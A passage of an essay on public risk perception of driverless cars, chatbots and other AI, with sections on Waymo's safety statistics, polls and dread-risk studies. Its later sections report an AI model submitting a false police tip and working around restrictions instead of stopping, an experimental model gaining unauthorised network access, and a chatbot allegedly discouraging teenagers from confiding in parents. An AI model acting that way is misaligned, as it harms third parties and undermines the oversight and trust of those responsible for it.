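Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, while Waymo runs a modern fleet. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers this, finding that over 25 million miles Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. No public data allow a comparison with professional taxi drivers or with sober drivers alone, though the comparison with sober drivers matters to a careful driver deciding whether to ride. Waymo's cities also have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has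 mapped in advance.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises another objection in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software, so old miles may be weak evidence of how safe today's car is. This is a fair warning about future updates, but it weakens the existing record less, because Waymo drove more than four-fifths of its miles after the end of 2024.

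The most important limitation is that the 82% figure covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison with human drivers there.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. A short calculation shows why. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, put the American death rate in 2024 at 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce about 3.2 deaths. The actual number would vary by chance, and if λ (lambda) is the expected number, the usual formula for rare events gives the probability of two deaths or fewer:

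P(0, 1 or 2) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

With λ at 3.2, the answer is about 38%. The rate has since fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, and its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. Both figures are estimates, and the second covers only a winter quarter.

| Official rate | Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected deaths in 270 million miles | Chance of two or fewer | Chance of none |
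|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.19 | 3.2 | 38% | 4% |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 43% | 5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 50% | 7% |

The 2025 rate best matches the dates of Waymo's driving. Even a record with no deaths would have been only borderline evidence that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

No one has shown that a Waymo caused a death, but *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a review by a Texas law firm, lists two fatal crashes involving Waymos before the end of June 2026. One was a collision of several vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, for which early reports did not blame the Waymo. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company's account in Boing Boing (2025), and another driver then hit him and fled.

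Each crash killed one person. Two deaths in 270 million miles are compatible with a true rate from 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the 2025 human rate to more than twice that rate. If deaths continued at the same pace, Waymo would need roughly three billion miles to show that its rate was lower than the human one.

The comparison is also rough, and its flaws bias it in opposite directions. The national rate includes rural highways, where crashes are often deadlier than in cities, so it probably makes Waymo look better than a purely urban rate would. But the way crashes between vehicles are counted makes Waymo look worse. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national figures count one death but the miles of both cars. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault. If each death involved 1.5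 vehicles on average, a human-driven fleet would be in about 4.5 fatal crashes on average over this distance, and the chance of two or fewer would drop from 43% to 18%.

The much stronger evidence on injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, since most things that prevent injuries prevent deaths too. But we can't assume that the 95% reduction in serious crashes also holds for deaths. Serious crashes include fatal ones, so the two deaths probably account for most of the three serious crashes in Waymo's record.

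### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path. The employee meant to be watching the road was looking at her phone. Uber stopped all its self-driving tests, and about a week later the state's governor suspended its permission to test there, calling the police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming".

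Dread, a named victim and a shocking video could all have contributed to this response, but the crash was also evidence of danger. If Uber's fleet had driven three million miles by then, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.04 deaths over the same distance. Investigators also blamed the company for supervising its operators badly, which gave officials a reason to expect more accidents.

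Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber crash and a later one involving a Cruise car were "sufficient to reduce public confidence and shut down" both programmes. This oversimplifies Uber's case, because the company resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh nine months after Herzberg's death and sold the division only in December 2020, when the pandemic had cut deeply into its ride-hailing business.

### Cruise in San Francisco

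In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers the company hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA, and later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a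 $500,000 criminal fine.

Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024.

A later crash suggests that the injury alone did not drive this response. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck an empty Waymo, according to the preliminary police account that Reyes describes. The company said its car had slowed and touched him at about 5 mph. The man died, yet Waymo was still operating in 15 cities three months later. The Cruise case differed because the car dragged the victim and the company failed to disclose it. Either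 could have led to a suspension, since a car that drives on with a person underneath it has a serious defect even if its maker reports everything. The concealment made matters worse because regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about such crashes. Two cases can't separate these causes, especially since Texas has traditionally regulated driverless cars more lightly than California.

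### Waymo on California's freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

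The ban was not an obvious overreaction, even though no one had been injured. The 82% reduction in injuries applies to a different kind of road, and the incidents were not the first. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page lists 13 Waymos that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California between 11 April and 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway service, recalled nearly 4,000 cars to correct the problem and began bringing the service back in late July. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV said it acted because cars were still entering areas "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" after these corrections.

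The November incidents therefore showed that the repair had not worked. The possible harm was also severe, because a car travelling at freeway speed could kill several workers at once. No one has published an estimate of how likely that was, so we can't tell whether the ban was proportionate to the expected harm. The ban was at least limited, since it covered only freeways and will end when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

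There is little sign that public alarm forced the decision. A driver's video of the Highway Patrol incident was popular on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but the DMV cited the repeated failures when it explained the ban. The ban is better evidence of how a regulator treats a known defect than of how the public perceives risk.

### Polls and passengers

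Single crashes evidently don't explain most of the changes in Americans' fear of self-driving cars. The motoring association AAA has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in the spring of 2018, which looks like an effect of Herzberg's death shortly before, and was still 71% a year later. But it rose even more, from 55% to 68%, between early 2022 and January 2023, months before the Cruise crash. It then fell to 66% in early 2024, when Cruise's troubles were still recent, and to 61% in 2025. Stories about driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, which many people confuse with driverless taxis, may have had as much influence as the crashes.

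People who have experience of self-driving cars usually have a higher opinion of them. Surveys of passengers are weak evidence of this, because people who are frightened of driverless cars don't book them. *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (Xu and colleagues, 2018), a field experiment, largely avoids this problem by measuring opinions before and after a ride. Trust rose among the 300 Chinese students in the experiment, though they rode in a supervised car on a test track. Penmetsa and colleagues (2019) surveyed pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where several companies were testing on public streets. Those who had encountered a self-driving car expected greater safety benefits than those who had not. Pedestrians and cyclists have less choice about encountering these cars than passengers do, but the respondents had still chosen to answer the survey.

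Passengers learn almost nothing about a car's safety from a pleasant ride, however. Someone who takes a five-mile trip every day for ten years covers about 18,000 miles. At Waymo's reported rates, the car would have about a 1% chance of being in an injury crash in that time, compared with about 7% for a human-driven car. Most passengers would see no such crash in either case. They can see that a car brakes smoothly and stops for pedestrians, but they would feel almost as confident in a car that was no safer than a human driver.

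### Whether fewer injuries are enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that a lower total of deaths and injuries is not the only legitimate test. His book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and his later work with the legal scholar William Widen set out several others.

Automated cars could reduce total deaths and still put some people at greater risk. If they cut a city's total road deaths from 100 a year to 50 while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 35, pedestrians would have lost safety so that people in cars could gain it, without being asked. Waymo's record on city streets does not support this worry, because injury crashes involving pedestrians have fallen even more than injury crashes in general. The published comparison does not cover road workers on freeways.

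Koopman also argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse careless driving. A person who drives through a red light and injures someone can't defend himself by pointing to 20 years without an accident. Koopman thinks a company whose computer does the same thing owes the victim the same duty of care, no matter how many other crashes the computer has prevented. Vehicle regulation already works somewhat like this, since a carmaker has to recall a model with faulty brakes even if the model is safer overall than the cars it replaced.

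Waymo accepts part of this reasoning. It says on its safety page that the crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it separately checks each version of its software for "absence of unreasonable risk". The remaining disagreement is about who should decide whether a risk is unreasonable, and whether outsiders can see enough of the evidence to check.

Koopman's argument is strongest where a company can correct a specific fault without losing the general benefit, as with cars that ignore construction barriers. It is weaker when the only remedy is to suspend the whole service, because passengers will then travel with human drivers, and a delay can itself cause deaths. California's freeway ban falls between these cases. It protects road workers from a known fault but also sends freeway passengers back to human-driven cars, and without a published freeway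 record nobody can say which effect is larger.

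## Chatbots and other AI systems: which harms alarm the public

Driverless cars are one use of artificial intelligence, and the worst harm they can cause, a fatal crash, is already familiar to drivers. Other AI systems forecast the weather, read X-rays, choose job candidates or keep lonely people company. Answers to a question about "AI" in general combine people's views of all these uses, so surveys are more informative when they ask about one use at a time.

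### How AI compares with older hazards

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI researchers about 71 things that AI might do or become within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk to themselves, benefit and overall value. The table gives some of the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

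| What AI does | Risk: public | Risk: researchers | Benefit: public | Benefit: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with old people in care | −6 | −23 | 26 | 43 |
| Helps me with my tasks | 2 | −35 | 29 | 76 |
| Makes medical diagnoses | 21 | 5 | 32 | 54 |
| Drives cars | 36 | −11 | 22 | 55 |
| Decides on medical treatments | 46 | 13 | 6 | 55 |
| Decides on hiring and dismissal | 58 | 56 | −30 | −2 |
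| Administers justice | 65 | 40 | −26 | 22 |
| Determines warfare | 66 | 72 | −23 | 1 |
| Is misused by criminals | 68 | 78 | −27 | −62 |

By these ratings, AI looks like a household convenience in some uses and more like nuclear power in others. The Germans saw almost no risk in an AI helper, but high risk and little benefit in AI judges or AI warfare. How much control people hand over seems to matter. Perceived risk was more than twice as high for AI that decides on the treatment as for AI that makes a diagnosis. The comparison with nuclear power is only a loose one, because Brauner and colleagues did not use the scales for dread, newness and control that place a hazard on the psychometric map.

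On average, the researchers saw less risk than the public did, especially in cars, but they saw more risk in warfare and crime. Their figures in the table are less reliable than the public's because about 25 researchers rated each item, and only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities.

The public rated the risk of AI destroying humanity, one of the 71 items, at 42, well below the risk of AI deciding who gets hired. Someone who ignored probability would have rated the destruction of humanity highest, because no personal harm could be greater. People must therefore have taken into account that it was unlikely, or else found it too remote to take seriously. Across all 71 items, however, the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15.

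In a Swiss survey reported in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) asked 923 people how much of each of 17 tasks AI should do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). Participants also rated the risk if something went wrong, from 0 to 100.

| Task | Preferred share for AI | Risk in case of error | Wanted no AI at all |
|---|---|---|---|
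| Searching for information | 67 | 40 | 2% |
| Forecasting the weather | 62 | 41 | 4% |
| Programming software | 62 | 52 | 4% |
| Composing a song | 33 | 25 | 17% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 72 | 13% |
| Driving a car | 28 | 71 | 21% |
| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 53 | 18% |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 71 | 24% |

Few people rejected AI outright, even in court. A task's risk was only weakly related to how much of it people wanted AI to do. The correlation in the published averages is about −0.30, partly because people want humans to write songs and novels, where an error hardly matters. When Michel and Siegrist controlled for how objective each task seemed, people wanted less AI in the riskier tasks. But 17 tasks are few for such an analysis, and it isn't clear what participants imagined when they gave AI 22% of a court judgment.

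People who thought AI was competent and fair wanted more of it, but those who thought it could intentionally do harm did not want noticeably less of it than others did. Perceived malice may matter more when people judge a harm that has already happened, as it did in the experiments on outrage at algorithmic discrimination.

### Risky and useful at once

According to the affect heuristic, people who see more risk in a technology should see less benefit. Brauner and colleagues found this clearly among the German public, where the correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.64, and more weakly among the researchers surveyed, where it was −0.30. The public placed 29 of the 71 items above the midpoint for both risk and benefit, including cars, medical diagnosis and AI that learns faster than humans. Both ratings can be high even when they are negatively correlated.

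The inverse link may also be weaker elsewhere. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports household interviews with 10,294 adults across China about eleven AI applications and AI in general. People who were more inclined to trust automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI. In some contexts, people who perceived more risk were more willing to adopt it.

Ding and colleagues call this "vigilant trust" and suggest that people who are open to a technology pay closer attention to everything it might do. They also suggest that people may feel free to use AI they consider dangerous if they believe the government controls it firmly. A simpler explanation is that heavy users have encountered more of AI's faults. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

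In both countries, perceived benefit predicted people's overall view of AI better than perceived risk did. Among the German public, perceived benefit had about twice the weight of perceived risk. People can therefore see AI as highly risky and still accept it, as most people do with cars.

### Four groups of Americans

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) uses a statistical method called latent class analysis to look for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, which averages hide. The data come from 5,255 American adults who answered a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024. The survey asked how concerned they were about six risks of AI, such as bias, job losses and misuse of personal information, and whether they trusted AI and thought it sufficiently regulated.

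The largest group, which Rafe and colleagues call Concerned Pragmatists (43%), was mostly "very concerned" about each risk. The Extreme Alarm group (29%) was "extremely concerned" about nearly everything, while Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) were "somewhat concerned". The AI Ambivalent (11%) were the least worried and the most trusting. Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, but demographic and political characteristics together explained very little about which group people belonged to.

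Rafe and colleagues regard the four groups as different in kind, but their descriptions suggest that three of them differ mainly in how strong an answer they chose, which could as easily be a difference of degree. The alarmed group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other local traffic problems as more serious than the other groups did. Rafe and colleagues read this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's theory that a worldview shapes many fears at once. But people who tend to choose the strongest answer on any questionnaire would produce much the same result.

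That habit can't be the full explanation, because the Moderate Skeptics, not the alarmed group, had the lowest opinion of AI drivers. A person's general worry about AI is therefore a poor guide to what they think of a particular system.

In an earlier study, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,700 Americans into five groups, using 2020 data on how people saw AI's benefits as well as its risks. The largest group, a third of the sample, was negative about AI, and another 28.5% were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Neither study found a group of pure enthusiasts.

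Questions that name a risk may raise concern. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, gave 139 students, most of them in computing or data science, a list of named risks and then ten descriptions of AI products that raised the same risks without naming them. The students expressed much more concern when the risks were named. Those who specialised in AI were more aware of the named risks but recognised fewer in the descriptions, and they were more willing to use the products. People who tell a poll that they worry about "bias" may therefore not have the same worry about a program that ranks job applicants. However, the two sets of questions were worded differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

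### Errors by radiologists and errors by machines

On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI program to grade osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, the program got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year preparing to use it, and its members were surprised at how sceptical they became. At a morning meeting, they asked the radiology department's staff what error rates they would accept from human readers and from AI on such X-rays. The average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

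Neither the program nor the staff's colleagues would meet the standard for AI. The program made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier test, and human readers doing a similar task disagree with experts 10–14% of the time.

The result is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. It comes from 44 employees, including secretaries but no patients, who all answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one person who would have accepted errors from AI 80% of the time and from humans 30% of the time. That answer may well have been a joke or a slip, but a rough calculation from the published figures shows that including it shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, and the result then just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

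Swedish women gave similar answers when interviewed about breast screening for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*. They were much readier to forgive a radiologist than a program for missing a cancer, because people make mistakes, and most expected technology to make none. Two of them were also stricter with technology because a fault in a program could affect everyone it screens, whereas a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers.

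Suppose radiologists at 100 clinics together miss about 100 cancers every year. A program that replaces them all misses 50 in most years, but one year in ten a faulty update raises the number to 550. The expected harm is still 100 missed cancers a year (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 550), but the program has the catastrophic potential that people dislike in nuclear reactors. One advantage of the program over radiologists is that a single correction can fix the fault at every clinic.

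Patients seem less strict about machines when they have to choose between complete services. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease* reports how people with this eye condition ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The options differed in error rate, speed, whether a human or AI made the decision, and whether it was checked. Patients cared most about accuracy and having a check. They cared little whether a human or AI made the decision or did the checking. However, some of the same patients commented that AI should not be used at all.

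So a person who says that machines must never make mistakes may still choose the more accurate machine. The ranking exercise is closer to the choice a health service faces, although it is also hypothetical.

Reducing the error rate of medical AI won't satisfy patients who object to it because they want a doctor's company. Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, surveyed 697 people in China, mostly recruited through social media. Of six ethical concerns, the one most closely associated with perceived risk was that AI would weaken human care. The differences between the six were modest, and the sample was not representative.

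### Evidence for and against algorithm aversion

Psychologists call reluctance to rely on algorithms "algorithm aversion". Michel and Siegrist cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm than a human for the same mistake. Several other studies found that patients preferred a human doctor's advice to a computer's.

Other experiments found no aversion to algorithms, or found that people preferred them. People relied more on algorithms than on other people for numerical problems with one correct answer. In work by Castelo and colleagues, people preferred algorithms for weather forecasts, data analysis, directions and stock market predictions. Germann and Merkle had participants act as investors and choose between a human fund manager and an algorithm. The participants showed no aversion to the algorithm and still trusted it after it made an error.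 The researchers explain this by saying that people in this role cared mainly about returns.

The evidence suggests that people's attitudes to algorithms depend more on the task than on a general dislike of machines. People are most wary of algorithms where a mistake could be serious or where they think the task needs judgement and taste. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which also suggests that there is no general dislike. A service that so many people choose to use can still alarm the public, and the most serious accusations against OpenAI concern what its chatbot wrote to vulnerable people.

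### The chatbot lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in a state court. They allege that its chatbot, ChatGPT, has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

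The states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. Iowa's attorney general called it a "fake friend". This is an accusation of betrayal, like the complaint that an airbag killed someone it was supposed to protect. The cases also have other features that tend to provoke outrage, including child victims and a single company to hold responsible.

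OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and asked for rules that cover the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also told reporters that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or building skills.

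Those figures describe typical teenagers, but the lawsuits are about unusual ones. If 999 teenagers use a chatbot for ten minutes a day and one uses it for five hours, the average is still just over ten minutes.

The suits are also an unreliable measure of public alarm. Attorneys general are politicians, and seven of these eight are Republicans. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023. Attorneys general also have a financial precedent, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its platforms. But Florida also sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia followed in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

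### Why individual cases cannot settle the net effect

Even a long list of deaths linked to chatbots could not show whether chatbots make suicide more or less common. The worldwide suicide rate is near 9 per 100,000 people a year. If OpenAI's weekly users died by suicide at that rate, and chatbots had no effect on anyone, the number of deaths would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

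That is about 2,000 a week. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of the world's population, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Many of those who died would have used a chatbot in their last days, and some would have written to it about their despair, as others confide in a diary or a friend. Some alarming chat logs would therefore exist even if chatbots did no net harm.

Chatbots could also be preventing deaths. Suppose they contribute to 500 deaths a year and prevent 1,000 by persuading people to call a relative or a doctor. The total would fall by 500, but the people saved would be as hard to identify as those whom safer cars would save. If the numbers were reversed, the total would rise by 500, but the lawsuits might look much the same, since many families never learn what a relative wrote to a chatbot. A change of 500 is also less than half of one per cent of 108,000,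 too small to stand out from the ordinary differences in suicide rates between years and countries.

None of this would excuse a death that the company could have prevented, and Koopman's argument about driverless cars with a fixable fault applies here too. If the company could easily have added a safeguard that would have saved one person, the thousand people the chatbot helped don't justify leaving it out, because the chatbot would have helped them with the safeguard in place. The choice is harder when a safeguard could do harm. For example, a chatbot that ended the conversation at the first mention of despair might leave someone with nobody to talk to.

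A court can also read the record of a conversation to see what the person who died wrote and how the chatbot answered, which population statistics can't show. The record doesn't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they don't have to prove a net effect, and a central question is whether OpenAI misled people about the safety of its product.

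### A false tip to the police

Some AI incidents attract attention although they hurt nobody. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by government agencies, during tests and internal work.

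The direct harm in Philadelphia was close to zero. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the company's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The delay is probably more informative than the false police report itself. A single odd action by one model is weak evidence of how often such actions occur. But if the company needed two months to notice this one, it may have missed others, so a low count of known incidents is less reassuring. In most of the disclosed cases, Claude had also worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which would matter far more in a system with access to something dangerous. These are sound reasons to treat the incident as a warning, but they don't show how likely a serious accident is. Anger at the delay also doesn't show that the public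 fears AI more than before.

### Single incidents and the law

Another incident led to official action within weeks. In a letter of 3 August 2026, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) told OpenAI that one of its experimental models had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. They accused the company of "unleashing" the model without reasonable controls. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama opened its own investigation and sent the company a subpoena later that month.

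The officials cited the incident, so it clearly prompted the letter and the investigation. Its influence on the October lawsuits is harder to judge. Six of the eight states that sued had signed the letter, but the suits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida, another signatory, had sued in June, before the letter.

Officials were also concerned about chatbots and children before any of these events. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a federal inquiry that began in September 2025 and a Senate bill the following month to ban AI companions for minors. It presents Kentucky's complaint as a model that other states could adapt to their own laws. Repeated cases, a legal template and a successful campaign against Meta probably contributed more to the October suits than any one death or malfunction.

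### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics of warnings about human extinction often argue that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits.

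Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them much more throughout. Worrying more about one danger of AI therefore does not seem to make people worry less about others.

The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines. Months of coverage or a real accident might have a different effect. The experiments also measured concern, which requires no trade-offs, while legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff. Catastrophic risk could still displace present harms on their agendas. The October lawsuits, at least, address both. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that, besides changes to ChatGPT, some of the states want limits on the development of self-improving AI unless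 its alignment with human values can be demonstrated.

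## What overreaction and underreaction have cost

Limits on a technology can prevent deaths, but they can also cause them by pushing people towards something more dangerous. To count the deaths prevented or caused, researchers have to compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The best-known counts concern travel after terrorist attacks and electricity after a nuclear accident. These counts vary widely because researchers make that estimate in different ways.

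### Driving instead of flying

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of them had driven instead and died on the road. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) examined road deaths in the first three months after the attacks, and *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the count to a year.

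Gigerenzer's baseline was the average number of fatal crashes in the same month of the years 1996 to 2000, plus nine a month because 2001 had been slightly above that average before September. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in each of the 12 months after the attacks. The excess came to 1,505 fatal crashes and 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 deaths he counts aboard the four planes.

The timing fits his explanation. Miles driven were growing by 0.9% a year before the attacks, by about 3% for the next 12 months, and by 0.5% after that. On rural interstates, where people make long trips, growth reached 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

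But the extra driving looks too small to explain so many deaths. Miles driven grew about two percentage points faster than before, while the surplus crashes equaled about 4% of a normal year's total. If the extra miles were as dangerous as the rest, they would account for roughly half the surplus, or 750 deaths.

*Driving fatalities after 9/11*, by the Cornell University economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, estimated a larger total after controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions. It put the extra road deaths at 344 a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in all. The published version has 327 a month and up to 2,300 in all, while an early draft had 1,200, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005). Blalock told the newspaper that people were either afraid to fly or put off by "the security hassles". Some of the deaths may therefore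 have resulted from airport queues rather than dread.

A rival explanation is that frightened people drove badly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes work by Alexander Rothman and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota on where the deaths happened. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) explains that Rothman's team considered the 2.9% growth in American driving after the attacks normal, because driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970. Road deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, where police also issued more traffic citations involving alcohol or drugs.

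Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with state-by-state figures. The average monthly increase in driving was 27.2 miles per inhabitant in late 2001, compared with 9.9 in the same months of earlier years. The increase was largest in states with a lot of highway per person, and deaths rose where driving rose, whether or not the state was near New York. These figures contradict the claim that driving had not increased, but they don't rule out stress as a second cause of the deaths. In a study reported by Harvard Medical School, American traffic deaths rose by 14.3% on the day after mass shootings, far too quickly for a change in travel plans to explain.

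*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* raises a more basic objection in its subtitle. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for whole populations. National totals can't show that the people who died on the road had given up flying. The state figures make a connection more likely but don't prove it. Extra driving probably killed several hundred Americans in the year after the attacks, more than died aboard the planes, but a toll of 1,595 seems to require worse driving as well.

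### The same fear in Madrid and London

Whether avoiding a danger kills people depends on what they do instead. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people in March 2004, and Spaniards avoided trains for about two months. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that they did not switch to driving, and that road traffic and fatal crashes both fell.

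In July 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in London. Ayton and his co-authors used earlier trends to predict travel and casualties for the rest of the year. Londoners made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than predicted, and counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% higher. There were 1,604 cyclist casualties in the second half of 2005, mostly injuries, compared with the predicted 1,390. Casualties in cars did not increase.

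The difference of 214 is slightly too high, because cyclist casualties were already 2.8% above the prediction before the bombs. Allowing for that leaves about 175. Part of the drop in underground travel was also due to reduced service rather than fear. Full service did not return until August, although passenger numbers stayed low after that.

### Japan after Fukushima

A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, and within 14 months Japan had shut down all its reactors. Utilities burned imported fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) argue that some people then heated their homes less and died in cold weather. They compared regions with different price increases and estimated that the increases caused about 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014.

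They compare this with the toll of the accident itself, which they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Deaths from higher prices in the 21 cities fall just short of that total of 1,362. Nationwide, they would exceed it within four years only if the rest of the country, with more than two-thirds of the population, responded in the same way. That is plausible, but people in smaller and colder places may heat their homes differently.

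The comparison also counts the evacuation as part of the accident. If we count it as part of the response, the accident caused about 130 deaths and the response at least 2,500. But officials in March 2011 did not know how much radiation would escape, and the radiation might have killed more than 130 people without an evacuation. Many of the evacuation deaths may still have been avoidable, since officials could have moved frail patients more slowly and with better care. The deaths from higher prices were not an inevitable result of closing reactors either, because the government could have helped people pay for heating.

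### Germany's nuclear exit

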